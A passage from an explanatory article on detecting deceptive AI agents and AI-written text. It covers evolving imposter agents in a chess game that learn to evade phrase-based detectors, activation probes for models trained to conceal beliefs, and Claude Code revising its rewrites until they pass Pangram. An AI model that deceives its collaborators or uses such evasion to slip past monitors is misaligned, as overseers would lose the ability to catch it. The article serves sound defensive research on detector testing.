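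High recall came with a false positive rate of 6.4%. A 20-turn game with three honest agents requires 60 verdicts on honest messages, so this rate means about four false accusations per game. If one flag were enough to expel an agent, nearly every game would lose an honest one.

A fine-tuned network with three billion parameters also caught 208 of the 240 imposters, with no false alarms. But its training data included 178 of the 240 strategies. If all 32 of its misses were among the 62 new strategies, it would have caught only 30 of them. Gemini's examples also came only from the earlier strategies, but it missed only one imposter in total, so it caught at least 61 of the 62 new ones.

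### Looking inside the model

Someone who runs the model can examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each piece of text. A linear probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that uses activations as features instead of bigrams. The limit on text detectors doesn't apply to probes, because two models can write the same sentence with different activations. Experiments are needed to determine whether lying changes the activations consistently.

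In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on factual statements that a model processed under instructions to be honest or deceptive. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold by pooling the scores of individual tokens from harmless responses instead of first averaging the scores for each response. Correcting this lowered the detection rate in a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

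Cooney and colleagues then compared prompted lies with lies by models trained to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They tested the same kind of probe and two alternatives. For the first, they asked the model "did you lie?" and examined the activations at its answer. For the second, they asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the possible lie and, without using activations, looked for a pattern in how strongly the model leaned towards yes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, so random guessing would score 0.5.

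| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the response | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The response probe still ranked most lies above honest answers, but its threshold no longer separated them, as happened with some detectors of AI-written text. Training wasn't the only cause of the drop, because the response probe and the unrelated questions still did poorly when the researchers used prompts instead of training to make models conceal the user's gender. But the probe on "did you lie?" scored 0.85 on the prompted models, so training probably did cause its lower score on the trained ones.

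A GPT-5.5 judge that read the models' written reasoning as well as their answers did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave the judge an advantage. A model that didn't write down its plans would be harder for this judge to catch.

Probes can also fail when only the style of the text changes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, and found that their AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style changed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that existing probes for detecting misuse also performed badly when inputs changed from short to long, and propose new designs that cope with this change.

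### How far the chess result carries over

On a pessimistic reading, the bigram detector's fall to an F1 of 0.017 is an extreme case of a general weakness. Other detectors in the chess study also struggled when trained on the first two generations and tested on the last two. On this broader test, the bigram detector scored 0.411, sentence embeddings 0.494 and the fine-tuned three-billion-parameter network 0.612. Even the network sometimes failed completely. It was nearly perfect on most third-generation strategies but scored zero on at least a dozen from the fourth generation, whose imposters had been given real honest messages to imitate.

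Probes and fine-tuned lie detectors fail less severely, but they did so without anyone trying to evade them. Cooney and colleagues didn't train their models to avoid detection, and a model trained that way might make the detectors fail more. Results also depend heavily on how researchers produce the training lies. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the instructions used in training explained 70% of the variation in probes' performance, and probes aimed at particular types of deception improved accuracy by an average of 20% across ten scenarios. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) therefore advises organisations to build probes for specific threats rather than look for a universal detector, although such probes only help against deception that someone has anticipated.

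A more hopeful interpretation is that phrase lists are unusually easy to evade, and that a failed probe may have learned too narrow a signal when a broader one exists. When *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* added varied styles to the training data, the probes' average AUROC on unseen styles was between 0.979 and 0.983. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* similarly reports that probes rely heavily on surface features of their training source, but that other patterns in the activations represent deception more abstractly and do transfer. When a language model chose the patterns that looked general, the probes closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable choice on a test about insider trading, but only 25% on one about deliberate underperformance.

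The Gemini judge's success with the later chess imposters is the best evidence that text alone can still be informative. Their messages had lost the phrases that the bigram detector needed, but still contained clues that a capable reader could use. The n-gram result is therefore a good reason not to trust any detector's in-distribution score, but it is weak evidence of how far a different detector's score would fall. The judge's result has a similar limit, because the imposters had evolved to evade classifiers of surface wording, not a judge like Gemini.

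## Can a failed detector be repaired, and how should it be tested?

The bigram detector that failed on the fourth generation of chess imposters was trained on the second. A new bigram detector trained on fourth-generation messages scored 0.990 on other fourth-generation messages. A failed detector is therefore easy to repair with enough labelled examples of the new text. But labels take time to collect, and the deceivers or the language models may change again in the meantime. The other repairs are meant to work with a few new labels or none.

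### Retraining on new texts

Further training on labelled examples of the new kind of text can make a detector much more accurate. A detector that Shen and colleagues trained on academic texts was right 72.7% of the time on exam essays, and 91.5% after further training on a separate set of labelled essays. When the essays also involved unfamiliar language models, further training raised accuracy from 67.7% to 88.2%. Adding more labelled text of the old kinds doesn't have the same effect. On the academic texts, a detector trained on one other collection had an AUROC of 0.920, while three detectors trained on that collection plus two others scored between 0.764 and 0.828.

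Retraining leaves a gap between when new text appears and when a new detector is released. Pangram, for example, needed about two months to catch up with GPT 5.4, even though labels were easy to get because anyone can ask a new model for text and know where it came from. Labels for a deception detector are harder to get, because somebody has to establish who was deceiving.

An opponent can also exploit the gap. Ren and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code read a detector's scores for rewritten abstracts and revise its rewriting instructions until the AI text usually passed as human. They then added the evasive text to the detector's training data and repeated the process. Retraining made evasion harder but did not prevent it. Claude Code needed 10 attempts to beat Pangram, 15 to beat the next detector and 35 to beat the last. In the final round, the retrained detector still caught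 only 49.2% of the newly disguised AI sentences.

### Recalibrating with twenty examples

Le Mercier and colleagues tried a much smaller repair on detectors trained on the first two generations. They gave each detector ten imposter messages and ten honest ones from a single later strategy, and adjusted its weights by one step to reduce its errors on them. They then tested it on other messages from the same strategy, and repeated this for 62 strategies.

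The bigram detector's mean F1 changed by 0.000. TF-IDF values are often a few hundredths, so with a learning rate of 0.01, even a completely wrong verdict changes a bigram's weight by only about 0.0003.

Larger steps made the detector worse. At a learning rate of 10, the highest tried, mean F1 fell by 0.187. F1 rose for 33 of the 62 strategies, but by only 0.008 on average, while it fell by an average of 0.408 for the other 29. A likely cause is the constant in the detector's formula, whose feature value is always 1. If the detector gives all twenty examples a probability near zero, its average error is 0.5, and one step adds 5 to the constant. The detector then flags nearly every message. This test had 75 honest messages for each deceptive one, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.026, and a strategy whose F1 started at zero would count as improved. For a strategy that the detector already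 caught, even a small shift could add enough false alarms to lower F1 sharply.

Recalibration also leaves the detector's list of 5,000 bigrams unchanged, so it can't give a weight to a phrase that wasn't on the list.

### How meta-training works

Meta-training makes a single step more useful by including that step in the training. Le Mercier and colleagues applied it to the network with three billion parameters. The network has a backbone, which turns a discussion into a list of numbers, and a small head, which turns those numbers into a verdict. Each round of training has five steps:

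1. Choose four of the early imposter strategies at random.
2. For each strategy, take ten imposter messages and ten honest ones, and adjust the head by one step. Leave the backbone alone.
3. Test the adjusted head on ten more imposter messages from that strategy and 50 more honest ones.
4. Use the errors on this test to change the backbone and the head's starting weights, so that the same single step would have worked better.
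5. Discard the adjusted heads and begin the next round.

In symbols, let θ be the backbone's weights, φ the head's starting weights and L the average error:

φ′ = φ − 0.01 × ∇L(θ, φ), measured on the twenty examples

training then reduces L(θ, φ′), measured on the sixty test messages

∇ is the direction in which the error rises fastest as the head changes. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces L(θ, φ), the error before any adjustment, so it does not train the backbone for a one-step correction. When a new strategy appears, a meta-trained detector needs only the second step, which takes seconds.

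Before recalibration, the two kinds of training gave almost the same F1 on the later generations, 0.616 with meta-training and 0.612 without. Recalibration raised the meta-trained detector's mean F1 per strategy by 0.193, from 0.547 to 0.740, and the ordinary detector's by 0.025. On three strategies that the meta-trained detector had almost completely missed, its F1 rose from 0, 0 and 0.073 to 0.722, 0.550 and 0.741. On another, it rose only from 0.036 to 0.079.

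Meta-training also reached its best version with about a quarter as many training passes through the network. But a smaller network, with 1.2 billion parameters, labelled every message honest after meta-training, though it had learned well from ordinary fine-tuning.

### The same idea for AI-written text

Shen and colleagues got smaller gains from a similar method. They used nine kinds of text for meta-training, then adapted the detector to a tenth kind with ten human and ten AI examples. Adaptation takes three steps and adjusts both the head and small sets of weights added inside the network. At a false positive rate of 1%, the average share of AI texts caught rose from 58.8% to 62.5%, though the share fell for three of the ten kinds. On the HC3 collection of questions and answers, adaptation lowered the share from 89.6% to 86.0%.

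Combining the adapted detector with the original worked better:

combined score = w × original + (1 − w) × adapted

w = 2 × |original − 0.5|

If the original gives a text 0.99 and the adapted detector gives it 0.20, w is 0.98 and the combined score is 0.974. The text still looks AI-written, but it now ranks below texts that both detectors score highly. The order of the highest scores matters a great deal when a detector may flag only 1% of human texts. The combination caught 69.0% of the AI texts across the ten kinds and 92.1% on HC3. Shen and colleagues report an improvement on all ten kinds. This is true of AUROC, but the share caught fell from 66.2% to 63.6% for the Reddit explanations. HC3 is the fairer test because Shen and colleagues picked this formula after comparing several on the ten kinds.

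The number of examples hardly mattered. With 5 to 50 examples per class, the adapted detector caught between 86.4% and 87.7% of HC3's AI answers. Shen and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the meta-trained starting point. But the detector without adaptation did better than that on HC3, so the adapted one may have learned very little from the examples.

### Resetting the threshold

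The gains in the chess study also depend on how rare deception is in the test.

| Detector | Change in mean F1, 1 deceptive message to 5 honest | Change in mean F1, 1 to 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Bigrams | 0.000 | −0.187 (largest step) |
| Network, ordinary fine-tuning | +0.025 | −0.033 |
| Network, meta-training | +0.193 | −0.134 |

The bigram detector's loss of 0.187 and the meta-trained network's gain of 0.193 therefore come from different tests. With 75 honest messages per deceptive one, recalibration made the meta-trained network worse too. Its recall rose from 0.478 to 0.693, but its precision fell from 0.819 to 0.361. If we treat these averages as one detector's results, its false positive rate rose from about 0.14% to 1.6%. With five honest messages per deceptive one, a 1.6% rate would still give a precision of nearly 0.9.

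The cause is the even mix of the twenty examples, which shifts the head towards predicting deception half the time. The standard correction for a new base rate overshot because it used that even mix as the old base rate. For a ratio of 1 to 75, it lowered every log-odds total by ln 75, or 4.32. Using the 1 to 5 ratio from meta-training as the old base rate would lower each total by only ln 75 − ln 5, or 2.71. A message with a total of 3.3 would then have a 0.64 probability of deception and stay flagged, whereas the larger correction lowers the probability to 0.27 and the message passes. Le Mercier and colleagues don't report a result with the smaller correction.

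Setting the threshold using only honest messages avoids the need for a correction. To flag one honest message in 1,000, the threshold should be the score that only one in 1,000 of them exceeds. Estimating that score takes several thousand honest messages, because with only 1,000 it would depend on a single message.

### Who supplies the first labels?

Recalibration requires ten messages known to be deceptive. Honest examples are easy to get, because an uncompromised discussion produces four every turn. Le Mercier and colleagues expect the old detector to find the deceptive ones. Someone would review its flags anyway before removing an agent, and each confirmed flag provides a label. If the detector flags a strategy a third of the time, this would provide ten labels within a few games. If the reviewer finds that an agent was an imposter for the whole game, its unflagged messages could also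 serve as examples. These would be especially useful because the old detector missed them.

This supply fails where recalibration would help most. The old detector had F1 scores at or near zero on the three strategies with the largest gains, so it flagged few or none of their messages. Someone would first have to notice a lost game, a failed task or a user's complaint, and then work out which agent was responsible. Le Mercier and colleagues did not simulate that process, and it would often fail in their games because most successful deceptions did little visible damage. Developers can also run their own imposters, as the chess study did, but this helps only if they think of the new strategy before they encounter it.

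Statistical tests can detect a change in the text without labels. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, looked for unannounced changes in language models that companies offer over the internet. They measured simple features, such as word count, in the models' reviews, news stories and tweets, then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the measurements from two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution. With 22,000 texts per sample and a measure of predictability as the feature, the test detected changes of four or five percentage points in the mix of two OpenAI models, but not a change of one point.

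A similar check might have caught the change in the chess messages. Imposters' recommendations grew from an average of 121 words in the second generation to 138 in the fourth, while honest ones stayed near 110. If one message in four comes from an imposter, the overall average rises by about four words, and comparing several hundred messages from each period would probably reveal that. The rise would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't show which messages are deceptive or whether the detector still works.

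### Adapting to unlabelled texts

Ren and colleagues adapt the detector without new labels. In their main form of test-time adaptation, it learns from a batch of the texts it has to judge. The method relies on many people using the same few models and rewriting tools, so that a large batch contains many disguised texts with the same peculiarities, even if any one of them may pass as human.

The program first trains a network to tell a set of known human texts from an unlabelled batch of human and AI texts. The network can't easily separate the batch's human texts from the known ones, but the AI texts stand out. The program then estimates how much of the batch is human. If 40% of the known human texts and 10% of the batch score above some high threshold, about a quarter of the batch is human, provided that no AI text scores that high. The program sets aside the most human-looking quarter,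 treats the rest as examples of AI writing, and trains the network again, repeating the process several times.

A short argument shows why this can work. Suppose a share h of the batch is human and a share a is AI-written, and consider only rules that pass every known human text. If such a rule also passes a share m of the AI texts, then

share of the batch that passes = h + a × m

This is smallest when m is zero, so the rule that passes as little of the batch as possible also catches all the AI text. The argument holds if some rule can separate human from AI text perfectly and the human texts in the batch are of the same kind as the known ones.

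The adapted detector caught 93.3% of the AI text that Claude Code had disguised to get past Pangram, while Pangram caught 27.0%. In the last round of the contest with Claude Code, the adapted detector's accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 69.3% for the detector that Ren and colleagues had only retrained. Training takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The comparison favours adaptation because the adapted detector had learned from unlabelled samples of the evasive text and Claude Code had no chance to respond. Ren and colleagues intend this, because they want a detector that adapts after the evader has acted. But they warn that somebody could submit misleading texts to corrupt the training.

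To handle changes in human writing, another version of the detector used known AI text, instead of known human text, with an unlabelled batch. It wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences from 2010 to 2020, while the rate for a fixed detector nearly doubled, but it also caught less AI text.

Ren and colleagues didn't test the method on deception. Honest chess messages could replace the known human texts, but the method would probably work poorly if each imposter in the batch used different wording.

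### What a sound test includes

The test texts should come from a later generation than the training texts. Withholding some strategies from training isn't enough. The meta-trained chess detector had an F1 of 0.985 on early strategies that it hadn't trained on, but 0.616 on the later generations. Related texts should also be kept together, either all in the training set or all in the test set. Shen and colleagues did this with reviews of the same scientific paper. When they pooled collections, they also removed any training text that shared a run of 30 tokens with a test text.

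Recall at a fixed false positive rate is more informative than AUROC if false accusations are seriously harmful. But to report recall at a 1% false positive rate, Shen and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of the *new* human texts exceeded it, which a user can't do without labelled texts of the new kind. A test should therefore also report how many human texts the detector flags at a threshold chosen in advance. It should include many human texts, because with 500 of one kind, a 1% false positive rate depends on the five highest-scoring ones.

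Testers should report a separate score for each strategy, language model or subject. The fine-tuned network had an overall F1 of 0.612 but scored zero on some later chess strategies, so it does not work on those strategies. Counting how many strategies improve can also mislead, as it did when the bigram detector improved on 33 of 62.

Every F1 score should be reported with the base rate. In the chess study's later test set, imposters wrote 1,382 of the 5,700 messages, so a program that flags every message would score 0.390. The bigram detector scored 0.411, which is barely better.

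A detector that measures only length is another useful baseline, but its description should state exactly which text it measures. Le Mercier and colleagues report an F1 of 0.692 for length on later imposters in one analysis and 0.241 in their main comparison. The first figure uses only the agent's recommendation. The second probably counts all five messages that the larger detectors read, four of which are the same for every agent in a turn. A reader who saw only the second figure could wrongly conclude that length is useless for detection.

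### N-grams as an audit of the data

A bigram detector is worth including as a baseline even if nobody intends to use it. If it scores near 1, short phrases are enough to separate the classes, so a high score for a more elaborate detector on the same test doesn't show that it does anything more sophisticated. The dataset may then be a poor test, especially if the task is supposed to require judging someone's intentions.

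A log-odds list can help find the cause. The auditor ranks the n-grams at both ends, checks that each occurs in many separate texts, and looks for its source in the prompts, the choice of subjects or the formatting. If "was initially" comes from the imposters' instructions, the auditor can give honest agents similar instructions or collect the messages again without the phrase. The auditor then trains a new bigram detector. If its score is still near 1, other giveaways remain.

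The chess study shows why the second check matters, since someone who checked only the imposters' end of the list would have thought the problem mostly solved. After the bans on imposters' typical phrases, 537 bigrams with extreme log-odds still marked the recommendations of fourth-generation imposters, but 1,552 now marked honest ones. Some of the new differences probably came from the bans. For example, fourth-generation imposters were told not to write "we" or "our" in their opening analyses, so using those words there became a sign of honesty.

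A low bigram score doesn't prove that a dataset is clean, because length or layout may still give the answer away.

### One message or many

A detector that misses most deceptive messages can still catch most deceivers if they keep writing. Le Mercier and colleagues used the meta-trained detector, without recalibration, in live games against 20 of the later strategies. It flagged 34% of the imposters' messages. If it flags each message with probability p, independently of the others, then

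probability of at least one flag in k messages = 1 − (1 − p)^k

False alarms accumulate by the same formula.

| Probability of a flag per message | Within 3 messages | Within 7 | Within 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposter, 34% | 71% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Honest agent, 1% | 3% | 7% | 18% |
| Honest agent, 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The last row shows the false positive rate that Le Mercier and colleagues measured in games without an imposter, one false flag in 3,184 messages. At that rate, a 20-turn game with three honest agents has about a 2% chance of at least one false flag. At the 1% rate that many studies of AI-text detectors use, the chance would be 45%. Because the measured rate is based on a single false flag, the true rate could plausibly be 0.17%, which would raise the 2% to about 10%.

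In another set of games, the detector silently expelled any agent it flagged. The median final position improved from 2.8 pawns behind to 2.6 ahead, slightly better than the median of 2.0 ahead for a group without an imposter. The detector expelled the imposter in 89% of the games, after seven decisions on average. It also expelled one honest agent, after the imposter had already gone. The study lists 20 games for this setting but describes only one in which the imposter survived, which would match the 89% figure if there were nine games.

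Le Mercier and colleagues consider these results a match for the formula, but if each message had an independent 34% chance of being flagged, the first flag would come at about the third message on average, and almost no imposters would remain unflagged after 20. The results probably differ because an imposter keeps the same strategy throughout a game, and the detector recognises some strategies far better than others. If it flagged 64% of messages from half of the imposters and 4% from the other half, the average would still be 34%, but it would catch only 62% of imposters within seven messages and 78% within 20.

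Requiring two flags before acting reduces false accusations. If messages are independent and the false positive rate is 1% per message, an honest agent's risk of being falsely accused over 20 messages falls from 18% to 1.7%, while the detector still catches 75% of imposters within seven messages. But false alarms may not be independent, because an honest agent whose ordinary phrasing resembles an imposter's could be flagged twice for the same reason.
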